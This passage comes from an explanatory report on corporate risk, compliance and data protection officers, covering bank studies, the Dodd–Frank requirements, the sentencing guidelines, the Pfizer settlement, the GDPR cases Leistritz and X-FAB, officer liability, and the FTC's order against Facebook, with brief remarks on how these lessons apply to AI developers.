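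It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli examined the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. The smaller share-price falls and fewer bad loans during the crisis were linked mainly to the committee's quality, while higher profits were linked mainly to the officer's pay. Over the longer period, neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself at different times.

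In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk departments held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the later version, neither link was significant once they fully accounted for the largest banks doing far more of this business. However, they cite research by Benjamin Keys and colleagues that found lower loan default rates at mortgage lenders where risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

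### Seven officers who reported to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied the risk officer's reporting line. They recorded how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 and measured shareholders' gains and losses between July 2007 and December 2008. The average bank lost 38 percent of its value.

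Aebi and colleagues found that about one bank in eight had a risk officer on its executive board, the group of top managers. Shareholders in these banks did no better than others after allowing for size, capital and other differences. For 85 banks, mostly larger ones, they also recorded whom the officer answered to. In seven, the officer reported directly to the board of directors, and returns were about 24 percentage points higher than at otherwise similar banks. In six, the officer reported to the chief executive, and returns were about 28 points lower.

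Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive who wants growth may not pass on a risk officer's warnings. This fits the earlier evidence about privacy officers, but thirteen banks are a small basis for it, and one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. At least 20 other banks in the group of 85 had a risk officer on the executive board but fell into neither category, perhaps because their filings did not describe the reporting line. Directors who already took risk seriously may also have been more likely to want the officer to report to them.

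Among the 85 banks in the study, having a risk committee was associated with lower returns during the crisis, but each additional committee meeting was associated with higher returns. By these estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year to offset the lower returns associated with having one.

### More of the riskiest derivatives

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. They measured the banks' holdings of derivatives instead of their share prices. According to the University of Toronto's summary, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which were credit derivatives, swaps, and options that banks negotiated privately instead of buying on an exchange. Those banks were no more likely to use older, safer kinds such as futures.

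The contrast makes the finding more persuasive, because holdings of the older contracts should also have grown if banks had simply appointed risk officers while their whole derivatives business was growing. It fits the theory that risk officers had their own professional reasons to favour the newer products, but could also fit moral licensing among other managers.

A bank planning to move into complex derivatives also had a good reason to appoint a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk departments, which fits this explanation. Holdings are also an imperfect measure of risk, because one contract can offset another. The study is therefore better evidence of what banks with risk officers bought than of how much they stood to lose.

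### Two ways to test a legal requirement

Banks in these three studies chose whether to appoint a risk officer and how much standing to give the post. A law that requires the appointment reduces this self-selection. Balasubramanyan and colleagues used two methods to study Dodd–Frank's requirements, and a small invented example shows how each works.

The difference-in-differences method compares how two groups change over time. Suppose a law forces North Bank to appoint its first risk officer, while South Bank already has one. On some scale of risk, North's score falls from 30 before the law to 18 afterwards. The appointment may not have caused the whole 12-point fall, because the economy is also recovering from a crisis. South's score falls from 28 to 20 over the same years, so a reasonable guess is that North's would have fallen 8 points anyway. The other 4 points are the estimated effect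 of the appointment.

The estimate is right only if the two banks' scores would have changed by the same amount without the new officer. Suppose the crisis had hit South harder, so that its score started at 36 instead of 28. South's score would then have fallen by 16 points, and the same arithmetic would suggest that North's new officer had added 4 points of risk, even though nothing about North was different.

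Regression discontinuity compares organisations just above and just below a legal threshold. Suppose a rule applies to banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and a bank's risk score normally rises by one point for each extra billion. If a bank with $49 billion scores 21, a bank with $51 billion should score about 23. If banks just over the threshold score 19 instead, the rule probably caused the 4-point difference, since banks on either side are otherwise much alike. This method works only if there are enough banks near the threshold and no other rule begins there. Both conditions are a problem with Dodd–Frank, which also applied its stress tests according to size.

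### What the requirement changed

Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied 94 listed banks from 2005 to 2015. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Their evidence on risk committees is stronger than the rest. The law required 14 banks to create or improve a risk committee, while 38 already had a suitable one. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, with no significant difference between them. They also found no sudden change in risk at the $10 billion threshold.

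There is much less evidence on risk officers. Of the 23 banks large enough to need one, 19 already had one when the law passed, so only four had to appoint one. Risk at these four rose, relative to the other 19, by 23 percent of the typical bank's risk. The threshold test was impossible because only three usable banks had assets close enough to $50 billion.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues nevertheless state in their summary that neither committees nor officers had a causal effect on risk near the thresholds. For officers, a more accurate conclusion is that the data can't show whether there was an effect. The apparent rise at the four banks probably has the same cause as the misleading result in the second version of the North and South example. Banks that already had a risk officer had seen larger increases in risk during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. When the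 researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer significant. Four banks are also too few to detect a moderate benefit.

They counted any executive with the word "risk" in the title as a chief risk officer. They could not tell from public documents whether the person reported to the committee, as the rules required, or had enough experience. Their study therefore tests whether having the title made a difference. It also covers only banks that had no risk officer until the law required one, and these may have been the banks least willing to listen to one.

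Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the requirement might have had little effect. After looking more closely at their risks, some banks might have cut back while others decided they could take on more. Or banks might have filled the posts without giving them any power, although the researchers wonder whether supervisors would have allowed this. Banks did write more about risk, with their filings using the word an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

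Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) also support the finding on committees in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* They studied banks between 2003 and 2018 that were large enough to come under the Dodd–Frank rule, or would have been had it existed earlier. They found no evidence that banks with a risk committee took less risk, either in the crisis or after a bank added a committee. Their explanation is that a board working for shareholders wants the most profitable amount of risk rather than the least possible, and directors who trust their measurements may reasonably decide to take more.

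### The post, its strength and its holder's goals

These results conflict less than they seem to because the researchers measured different things. In a hypothetical example, three banks each appoint a chief risk officer. At Ash Bank, the officer is a middle manager with an impressive title. Birch's officer is one of the bank's five best-paid executives, answers to an experienced committee and judges success by the losses the bank avoids. Cedar's officer is just as senior but judges success by profit per unit of risk. Risk stays the same at Ash, falls at Birch and rises at Cedar.

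A researcher who records only the title might find no average effect at these banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues were in roughly this position, as were Stulz and colleagues in their study of committees. A researcher who records seniority, as Ellul and Yerramilli did with their score, would separate Ash from the other two banks. The result would still depend on how many senior officers were like Birch's and how many were like Cedar's.

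*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) gives direct evidence that risk officers' aims and methods differ. Mikes studied two banks in detail and interviewed risk staff at five others. In some banks, risk managers measured more and more kinds of risk and used the results to judge how well each part of the business was doing. In others, they doubted that numbers could capture the most important dangers, and gave senior managers scenarios and expert opinions instead. The managers who favoured measurement were better at establishing an independent department. The sceptics kept a less distinct role so that they could influence decisions in the business units. A score based on rank and formal independence could miss much of the sceptics' influence.

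Two of the studies still conflict. Ellul and Yerramilli studied many of the same large American banks as the Pernell team, over almost the same years, but found less risk where the Pernell team found more risky products. The studies' different measures could explain some of the gap, since a bank can buy more derivatives without suffering larger falls on its worst days, at least for a time. The board may explain more of it. In Ellul and Yerramilli's crisis results, safety was mainly associated with a committee that had financial experience and met often. An ambitious risk officer may do far less harm when such a committee asks questions than when nobody does. No study described here measured the post, its strength, the holder's goals and the board's attention in the same banks, so this explanation remains untested.

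### Silicon Valley Bank and the public's share of the losses

Most of these measures of risk come from share prices, which don't reflect losses that fall on people other than shareholders. Suppose a bank has $5 of its shareholders' money and $95 of deposits, and can make a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $10. The shareholders gain $10 if the bet wins but lose only their $5 if it fails, because the government's deposit insurance covers the rest. On average the bet earns nothing, but the shareholders gain $2.50 and the insurer loses $2.50, so a risk officer who serves the shareholders well would approve it.

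In *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026), David Wishnick, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that Congress meant the Dodd–Frank committees to correct this conflict and that the Fed never made them do so. He examined the committees' functions and members, how the members are paid, and whether they face penalties for failure. The Fed did not explicitly require the committees to protect the bank's soundness for the public's sake, and it let them follow shareholder-centred risk management. It also did not link directors' pay to safety or hold members to account when they knowingly or recklessly let a bank exceed its limits.

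Wishnick's main examples, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), both collapsed in the banking panic of March 2023. Credit Suisse's American risk committee had allowed lending to one family's investment firm that lost the bank $5.5 billion. SVB's risk committee tolerated breaches of important internal controls and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. SVB's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

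SVB had also been without a chief risk officer for much of 2022, although its assets of about $200 billion put it far above the threshold at which the rules required one. The evidence that the vacancy caused the bank's failure is weak. SVB had bought most of its long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, by the end of 2021, while it still had a risk officer. And if the committee tolerated breaches of the bank's controls, it already had plenty of warnings. An officer could have pressed the bank to sell bonds or insure itself against higher rates in 2022, but the people who would have had to agree were already accepting the risk. Leaving the post empty for months was probably another sign that the bank gave the work little weight.

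Stulz and colleagues give a somewhat different picture of the Fed's role. They interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees and found that regulatory business took up much of the committees' time, and that many chairs dealt directly with government supervisors. Supervisors may therefore push a committee towards caution even if its written purpose doesn't mention the public. Stulz and colleagues cite research finding that banks receiving more attention from supervisors took less risk. Three of the four authors have ties to the industry: Stulz advises financial firms, James Tompkins has worked for banks as a governance consultant and expert witness, and Rohan Williamson chairs a bank's board. SVB shows that a committee under Fed supervision can still let its bank fail.

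Wishnick proposes that the Fed rewrite committees' charters, change how their members are paid, and take action against individual directors when a committee fails badly. He accepts that this could make it harder to recruit directors and discourage people from sharing bad news. His argument also bears on the risk officer, who reports to the committee. Dobbin (2016), in *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, argued that risk experts had tied their role to shareholder value to make that role secure. If the officer and the committee both aim to serve shareholders, the arrangement may work as they intend and still leave the public exposed. The same question arises in any company whose owners gain from risks that other people partly bear, including AI developers.

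### Evidence from outside finance

The closest parallel outside banking comes from research on equal opportunity at work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined the workforce figures that employers had to report to the federal government with a survey of which diversity measures each employer had adopted and when.

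Training managers to avoid bias, and including diversity in their performance reviews, did the least to increase the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains came when employers made specific people responsible for increasing diversity, through a diversity committee, specialist staff or a plan with goals. Training and mentoring also worked better at these employers.

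The same researcher found that putting someone in charge helped in one field and apparently backfired in another. The goals of the people in charge may explain the difference. The diversity staff's job was to change the figures that the study measured, while many bank risk officers were trying to improve returns. The government also collected workforce figures every year, so it could see whether an employer's management had changed. But employers chose these measures themselves, and some may have appointed diversity staff because they already intended to promote more women and black employees. The gains would then partly reflect that intention, just as a bank with a strong risk department may be safer partly because it was already cautious.

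Neither Bamberger and Mulligan nor Waldman produced comparable figures for privacy officers. One obstacle is the lack of a measure like a share price or a workforce report. The number of data breaches a company discloses is a poor measure, because a good privacy office may discover and report more of them. The number of completed privacy assessments is also a poor measure, as the State Department's claim of 151 percent compliance suggests. The work of chief compliance officers is similarly hard to measure, since a rise in reported violations could mean more wrongdoing or better detection.

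A legal threshold could help with part of the problem. The German law of 1977, for example, set its main threshold at five employees, so a researcher could in principle compare firms where four people processed personal data by computer with firms where five did, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks on either side of $10 billion. The researcher would also need a record, from a source other than the privacy officer, of how each firm treated people's data.

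## What law has required for compliance and data protection officers

Regulators often add a requirement after an earlier one has disappointed them, so statutes, settlements and court rulings are useful evidence of what regulators have learned to ask for. They rarely show whether an officer prevented any harm. American rules first called for companies to put a senior person in charge of compliance, and later addressed that person's access to the board and independence from the company's lawyers. European law protects data protection officers from dismissal for doing their jobs.

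### Smaller fines and access to the board

The American sentencing guidelines of 1991 offered smaller fines to companies with an effective compliance programme. To qualify, a company had to show due diligence, meaning reasonable steps to prevent and detect crime. Under the early text reproduced by LSU Law Center, a crime did not by itself prove the programme ineffective.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2016), a company's base fine depends on the offence, and its culpability score sets the minimum and maximum multipliers applied to that fine. Every company starts with five points, and an effective compliance programme removes three. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else affects the score, a company without such a programme has multipliers of 1 and 2, which give a guideline range of $10 million to $20 million. A company with one has multipliers of 0.4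 and 0.8, which give a range of $4 million to $8 million.

The 1991 text dealt mainly with the senior people whose names were attached to the programme, and much less with whoever did the daily work. In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which directed the U.S. Sentencing Commission to review the guidelines. The Commission's *Remedying Harm from Criminal Conduct, and Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2005) presents the new requirements as its response.

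The amendments took effect in November 2004. In the version printed by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013), senior managers still carry overall responsibility, but the company must also put particular people in charge of the programme day to day and give them "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access" to the directors. Those people report periodically to senior managers and, where appropriate, to the board or one of its committees. FindLaw's *Compliance Programs to Detect and Prevent Crime* defines "high-level personnel" as people with substantial control over the organisation or a substantial role in making its policy, such as the head of a major business unit. A compliance manager with daily responsibility might rank well below them and still have the right to go to the board.

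A further amendment in 2010 gave companies a financial reason to let their compliance officers report directly to the directors. Until then, a company generally lost the reduction in its fine if a senior executive had taken part in the crime. It can now keep the reduction if its compliance officer has express authority to report personally to the directors, promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about the programme. The programme must also have discovered the offence before outsiders did, the company must have reported it promptly, and nobody running the programme can have been involved.

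Judges have rarely given companies credit for having a compliance programme, and have more often ordered them to create one. LRN, which sells compliance training, reports that courts have ordered nearly a fifth of the organisations sentenced since 2000 to do so.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule

In December 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule for registered investment advisers, firms that manage or advise on other people's money. Each adviser had to adopt procedures to prevent violations, review them every year and name a chief compliance officer to run them (Paul Hastings, *Securities and Exchange Commission Adopts New Rules Requiring Compliance Programs*, 2004).

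The SEC's reasons had as much to do with its own limited resources as with advisers' behaviour. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule 206(4)-7* explains that the agency wanted to use those resources better by relying on firms' own programmes as the first line of protection for investors. A commentary published by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, said this might be the most significant rule the SEC had ever adopted for advisers, although it dealt only with procedure. Inspectors could concentrate on firms with weak programmes, which the commentary agreed were more likely to break the law. As in the early bank studies, though, the link might exist because more cautious firms both set up stronger programmes and break the law less often.

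At the same time, the SEC adopted a second rule, for mutual funds, that protected compliance officers much better. A fund's board, including most of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal. The officer sends the board a written report every year and meets the independent directors without management present. The rule also forbids people at the fund from pressuring or misleading the officer.

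The adviser rule contains none of these protections. An adviser may have no independent directors, and the owner of a very small firm can be its chief compliance officer. The SEC therefore made compliance officers more independent only where a board already existed to protect them. An AI risk officer at a start-up whose founders control the board would be in a position closer to that of an adviser's compliance officer than a fund's.

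### Why Pfizer's compliance chief stopped answering to its lawyers

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, who polices fraud against government health programmes, borrowed heavily from the sentencing guidelines. *DOJ and Sentencing Commission Guidelines* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Health Care Compliance*, quotes the inspector's advice that a hospital's governing body should begin by formally committing to every element of a compliance programme. In settlements with companies accused of fraud, the inspector could also demand that they change their reporting lines.

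In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to resolve criminal and civil allegations that it had illegally marketed several drugs. In the civil part, worth $1 billion, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company had promoted drugs for uses that government health programmes did not cover and had paid doctors to prescribe them. Pfizer denied the civil allegations, except for some improper promotion of the antibiotic Zyvox, which it acknowledged.

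Pfizer pointed out in its announcement of the settlement that it already had a chief compliance officer. According to *Pink Sheet's Lessons From The Pfizer Off-Label Settlement*, government lawyers concluded that good policies mean nothing if employees do not follow them. Pfizer also signed with the US health department's inspector general a five-year corporate integrity agreement that changed the officer's job. The officer had to belong to senior management, report directly to the chief executive and report at least quarterly to the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts), and could go to that committee at any time. The officer could not be, or work under, the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) or the chief financial officer.

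According to ABA Journal's *Pfizer GC Loses Compliance Chief Role Under $2.3B Drug Marketing Settlement*, separating the compliance chief's role from the general counsel's should remove a conflict of interest and stop company lawyers from reviewing or editing the compliance officer's reports. Suppose a compliance officer learns that sales staff are promoting a drug for an unapproved use. The officer wants to write down how many doctors the staff visited and which managers knew, so that the company can stop it. But the general counsel may have to defend the company in court, where the memo could be the other side's best evidence. If the general counsel is the officer's boss, the directors may receive a softer version of the memo or none at all.

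Company lawyers reply that professional rules already require a lawyer who learns of a serious violation to report it up the organisation, if necessary to the board. They also argue that when lawyers direct an investigation, attorney–client privilege makes it easier for the company to keep interviews confidential, so employees may speak more openly. They add that a separate compliance department might hear about problems later, and that managers could play its advice off against the lawyers'.

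These replies show that separating compliance from the legal department has drawbacks, especially for the flow of information. They do not answer the objection about editing, because a general counsel who takes serious matters to the board still decides which matters are serious. Letting the compliance officer speak to directors without the general counsel's approval would address that objection, even if the officer worked in the legal department.

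Later settlements allowed some mixing of compliance and legal reporting lines. Pfizer's 2012 agreement with prosecutors over foreign bribery, discussed in JD Supra's *The CCO Co-Equal to the General Counsel*, required the company to keep a senior executive as chief compliance and risk officer. This officer reported to the chief executive and periodically to the audit committee, but the compliance heads of individual business units could report through either that officer or the general counsel. Prosecutors seem to have cared most about separating the two roles at the top. Neither agreement can show whether separation reduced wrongdoing, partly because only companies already in trouble sign such agreements.

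### Winning acceptance from colleagues

A settlement that puts a compliance officer in senior management does not guarantee that sales managers will cooperate with the officer. Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014) interviewed ethics and compliance officers about this problem for *Legitimating the Legitimate*. Regulators and other outsiders assumed that a large company should have such an officer, but colleagues often doubted that the job was useful. Officers had to keep working for an acceptance that the law seemed to have given them already.

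The officers tried to win influence by building relationships with managers and showing that their work helped the business. Support from top executives mattered a lot, since employees noticed whether their leaders took the officer seriously. This matches what leading privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan. The approach also carries the danger that Pernell and her colleagues saw in banks, where risk managers gained influence without restraining risk. The evidence again comes from officers describing themselves, so it shows what they found difficult better than it shows which tactics changed a company's decisions.

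### What European law promises a data protection officer

The GDPR's protections for data protection officers are more detailed than those in the American guidelines. Article 37 requires public authorities, except courts acting in their judicial capacity, to appoint an officer. The same requirement applies to organisations whose core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records. The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection and may be an employee or an outside contractor.

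Article 38 requires an organisation to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue concerning personal data, and to provide the resources for the work. The organisation may not instruct officers how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation can give the officer other duties as long as they do not create a conflict of interests.

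Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the data protection officer advises the organisation and its staff, monitors compliance, gives advice on data protection impact assessments when asked, and deals with the regulator. The article does not give the officer power to forbid anything.

A European version of the thermostat company would almost certainly need an officer, because it records what households do around the clock. The product team would have to involve the officer in June, and the product manager could not tell the officer what to conclude. The officer could take a disagreement to the chief executive and ask the regulator about it. On 1 October, the company could still ignore the officer's advice and start selling estimates of when houses are empty, although a regulator might later hold that decision against it. The GDPR therefore guarantees the officer the right to be consulted and a form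 of the right to escalate, but not the authority to stop a launch.

### Leistritz and X-FAB

Protection from dismissal depends heavily on which reasons the law accepts. Leistritz, a German company, appointed its head of legal affairs as data protection officer on 1 February 2018. In July it gave her notice, saying it was reorganising and would outsource both legal advice and data protection. The account of the case contains no sign that she had annoyed anyone by enforcing the rules.

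The GDPR forbids dismissing data protection officers for performing their tasks, so a genuine reorganisation would not break it. German law is stricter. A company that is required to have an officer can end that person's employment only for "just cause" serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after the person leaves the post. In one case, German courts found that a reorganisation was not such a cause, while the company argued that national law could not add to the European rule.

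The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). A country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as the protection does not defeat the regulation's purpose, for example by preventing a company from ever removing an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job. The ruling matters because employers rarely admit to punishing an officer. Under the GDPR alone, the officer would have to argue that the reorganisation was a pretext, whereas German law requires the employer to have a serious reason, whatever its motive.

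In 2015 X-FAB Dresden, a German subsidiary of a semiconductor group, appointed the chair of its works council, an employee since 1993, as its data protection officer. Its parent company and its sister companies in Germany appointed him too. In December 2017 the companies dismissed him from the role at the request of the data protection commissioner of the state of Thuringia. He sued to keep the role, and two German courts ruled in his favor.

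In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that national law may require just cause for dismissing a data protection officer, but added that it may not keep in place an officer who cannot work independently because of a conflict of interests. To avoid such a conflict, an officer may not hold another role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then be reviewing his or her own decisions. National courts must apply this test case by case.

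Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2023), held in June 2023 that the chair of a works council could not also be the company's data protection officer, because the council decides which employee data it needs and what to do with them, and the chair represents the council in carrying out its decisions. The dispute had lasted five and a half years. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could be the officer. DLA Piper's *Holding simultaneous roles as works council chairperson and company data protection officer* (2024) concludes that an employer can remove an officer who is also the chair.

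After the X-FAB rulings, a works council can still be a privacy officer's ally, but its chair cannot also be the privacy officer. European law does not apply to the American government's chief AI officers, but the same conflict-of-interest test would call into question their dual role of promoting AI and overseeing its use.

### What 17,490 replies revealed

By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered a data protection officer, according to research cited in the European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). In 2023, 25 of the European data protection regulators that belong to the board investigated whether officers received what the GDPR requires. They sent questionnaires to 61,962 organisations and officers, and 17,490 replied.

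In the median country, 46 percent of officers worked full-time in the role. Only 23 percent of respondents there said that the organisation consulted its officer on every data protection issue, and another 28 percent said it did so 75 to 99 percent of the time. Officers most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year. On average across countries, 17 percent of respondents said that the organisation expected no such reports, and in four countries the share was 30 percent or more.

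Officers in public bodies had fewer resources than those in companies. In the four countries where regulators questioned only private organisations, an average of 91 percent of respondents had enough resources, compared with 66 percent in the six countries where they questioned only public ones. Public-sector officers were about half as likely to have a budget (27 percent compared with 57 percent) and less likely to have a deputy. The GDPR requires public bodies to have an officer whatever data they process, so the legal mandate seems to have produced many posts but relatively little funding.

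Some respondents described clear breaches of the law. In the median country, 14 percent said the officer received instructions on how to do the job, and 17 percent said the officer took part in decisions about processing personal data, the type of role at issue in X-FAB. At most 4.35 percent of respondents in any country said an organisation had dismissed or punished its officer for doing the job.

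Organisations wrote most of the replies and had an obvious reason to look good to a regulator. Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* made the same point. The EDPB published separate averages for organisations and officers, and the officers were less positive on most questions.

| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation has a written description of the officer's tasks | 86% | 71% |
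| The officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation consults the officer every time | 28% | 21% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |

The gap suggests the overall figures are too favourable but does not show by how much. Sixteen regulators questioned organisations, seven questioned officers and two questioned both, so the columns mostly compare different countries. The averages also give a country with 10 replies the same weight as one with more than 10,000.

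The survey did not define what counted as consulting an officer, and a firm that consulted its officer every time might be leaving the officer to make its decisions, which would be a conflict of interests. A question about written records avoids much of this difficulty. In the median country, only 35 percent of respondents said that the organisation always documented its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. Documenting them would be an easy way to strengthen an officer who cannot stop a project, because a manager who has to sign a refusal may think harder about it and a regulator can read it afterwards.

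The EDPB called the results "encouraging" in its press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). In the IAPP article, Natalija Bitiukova, IKEA's data protection officer, was more worried by officers who had not been given all the tasks the law requires or could not reach top management, which she said "fundamentally undermines the nature of the role". Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million, or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaking the rules on officers. Enforcement has varied by country. The Belgian authority made eight decisions about officers between April 2020 and August 2023, on issues including independence, conflicts of interest and failure to report to top management. The Dutch authority had mentioned the officer's position in several fines but had never issued a decision on that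 alone.

### Germany may drop the duty it invented

Germany's federal law still goes beyond the GDPR by requiring an officer in any company where at least twenty people regularly process personal data by computer. The threshold was ten when Leistritz and X-FAB went to court, and rose in November 2019.

In March 2024 parliamentary committees recommended repealing this national duty, according to DataGuidance's *Germany* (2024). By July 2026 the governing coalition was planning blanket exemptions for small and medium-sized companies. These would take 99 percent of German companies out of data protection law, according to Dachwitz's *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (2026). In December de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026) reported that the Interior Ministry was removing the duty to appoint officers, and accused the ministry of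 keeping quiet about the consequences.

A German company needs just cause to dismiss its data protection officer only if the law requires it to have one. If parliament abolished the national requirement, a company that the GDPR does not require to appoint an officer could keep one voluntarily, but that officer would lose the protection that won the Leistritz case. The GDPR would still ban dismissing the officer for doing the job, but violations are harder to prove.

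The German government also plans to reorganise supervision. The Bundesregierung's *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* (2026) presents the reform as a way to apply data protection law uniformly and reduce the burden on companies. Dachwitz's *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (2026) reports that oversight of business would move from the state authorities to the federal commissioner. A single large regulator might give more consistent answers, but have less time for the meetings through which German data protection officers have won support from the state authorities.

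South Korea has moved the other way. Since March 2024, organisations there that handle large amounts of personal data have needed a chief privacy officer with at least four years' relevant experience, including two in privacy. They must also let the officer report directly to the chief executive or the board.

### Officers as defendants

Although laws on independence protect officers from their employers, officers can still face personal liability in cases brought by prosecutors, regulators and shareholders, sometimes for decisions that somebody else had the power to make. In 2003, as the SEC prepared to hire 710 more lawyers, accountants and examiners, the law firm Wiggin and Dana told securities firms to expect more personal liability for compliance officers. Two of the cases that most alarmed officers came later and involved heads of computer security, who, like privacy officers, must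 warn colleagues about risks that those colleagues create.

In 2016 hackers took data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report software flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, but nobody told the agency about the new one. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

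Timothy Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product updates Russian hackers had used to enter its customers' networks. In October 2023 the SEC sued him and the company for misleading investors about its defences. The SEC relied partly on internal presentations in which Brown had described weaknesses that the company's public security statement did not mention. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed the claim about the public statement to continue. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

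In January 2023 a Delaware court held that corporate officers have a duty of oversight, as directors have had since the Caremark case of 1996. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the areas they run and must report serious warning signs upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company, while most other officers answer mainly for their own departments. The case arose when McDonald's shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. They had to show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. On the claim against Fairhurst, the court decided only that it was strong enough to proceed.

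Whether liability strengthens an officer depends on what the officer is liable for. Sullivan was convicted of concealment, so any security or privacy chief has a very good answer to an executive who wants to keep a breach from a regulator. The officer can explain that the request is a crime and that both of them might face trial. The conviction doesn't help an officer argue that a product is too risky to launch.

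The Delaware duty is useful in a different way, because even an officer without a veto can meet it by reporting bad news to superiors. At the thermostat company, a privacy officer who believed that burglars might obtain the company's estimates of which houses were empty would have a personal reason to write to the chief executive, and perhaps to the board. The chief executive would then have a duty to consider the warning. But officers could also report everything to protect themselves, producing a great deal of the defensive paperwork that Waldman observed.

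The SolarWinds case is the most likely to deter people from the job. Brown's frank descriptions of the company's weaknesses became evidence against him, and he spent two years as a defendant in a case that the SEC abandoned. Officers who draw the obvious lesson will put less in writing, although regulators want them to put more. Experienced candidates, who have other offers, may refuse the job or insist that the company insure them and pay their legal costs.

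The risk is worst for an officer who has responsibility without authority. The official guidelines on data protection officers avoid this by making the organisation, not the officer, answerable for breaking data protection law. Even so, about a fifth of respondents to the European survey said their organisation had made the officer responsible for whether its processing was lawful. Such an officer could be overruled and then blamed for the result. A company that gives its officer this much responsibility should, in fairness, also give the officer the power to refuse approval, or at least keep a written record of who overruled the officer and why.

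## Facebook and Twitter under federal privacy orders

A consent order lets a regulator redesign an officer's job at one company, as American health officials did at Pfizer. In July 2019 Facebook accepted a much longer list of conditions from the FTC than Pfizer had from health officials. The FTC's earlier cases had already strengthened privacy officers at other companies. Twitter had been under an FTC order for more than eleven years when its privacy, security and compliance chiefs resigned together in November 2022. Each company had one dominant leader. Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of Facebook's shareholder votes, and Elon Musk had just bought Twitter.

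### The terms Facebook accepted

The FTC alleged that Facebook had violated its 2012 order with the agency by deceiving users about how much control they had over their personal information. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle, without admitting or denying most of the allegations. After a court approved the settlement in April 2020, the FTC added its terms to the 2012 order, so people often call the amended order the 2020 order.

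The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required Facebook to put one or more "designated compliance officers", including the chief privacy officer for product, in charge of its privacy programme. A privacy committee of independent directors must approve these officers, and removing one requires a majority vote of the committee, so Zuckerberg can't remove an officer alone.

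Zuckerberg can't easily replace the committee either. A second group of independent directors must recommend anyone who joins or leaves it. In their 2019 majority statement, the FTC commissioners who approved the settlement pointed out that shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a member, more than Zuckerberg holds. But the order doesn't cover the compliance officers' pay or budget, or change the directors' legal duties. Wishnick's criticism of bank risk committees applies here too, because directors who owe their duties to the company are overseeing a programme meant to protect its users.

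An outside assessor approved by the FTC checks the programme every two years for 20 years and meets the committee each quarter without managers present. The assessor may not rely mainly on managers' assertions. Waldman saw such reliance as the weakness of Google's 2012 assessment.

Every quarter, the chief executive and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC that the programme complies with the order and that the company has corrected or disclosed every serious failure they know of. The order names Zuckerberg as the chief executive who signs. Once an officer tells him about a serious failure, it is therefore risky for him to sign the next certificate unless the company has corrected or disclosed it.

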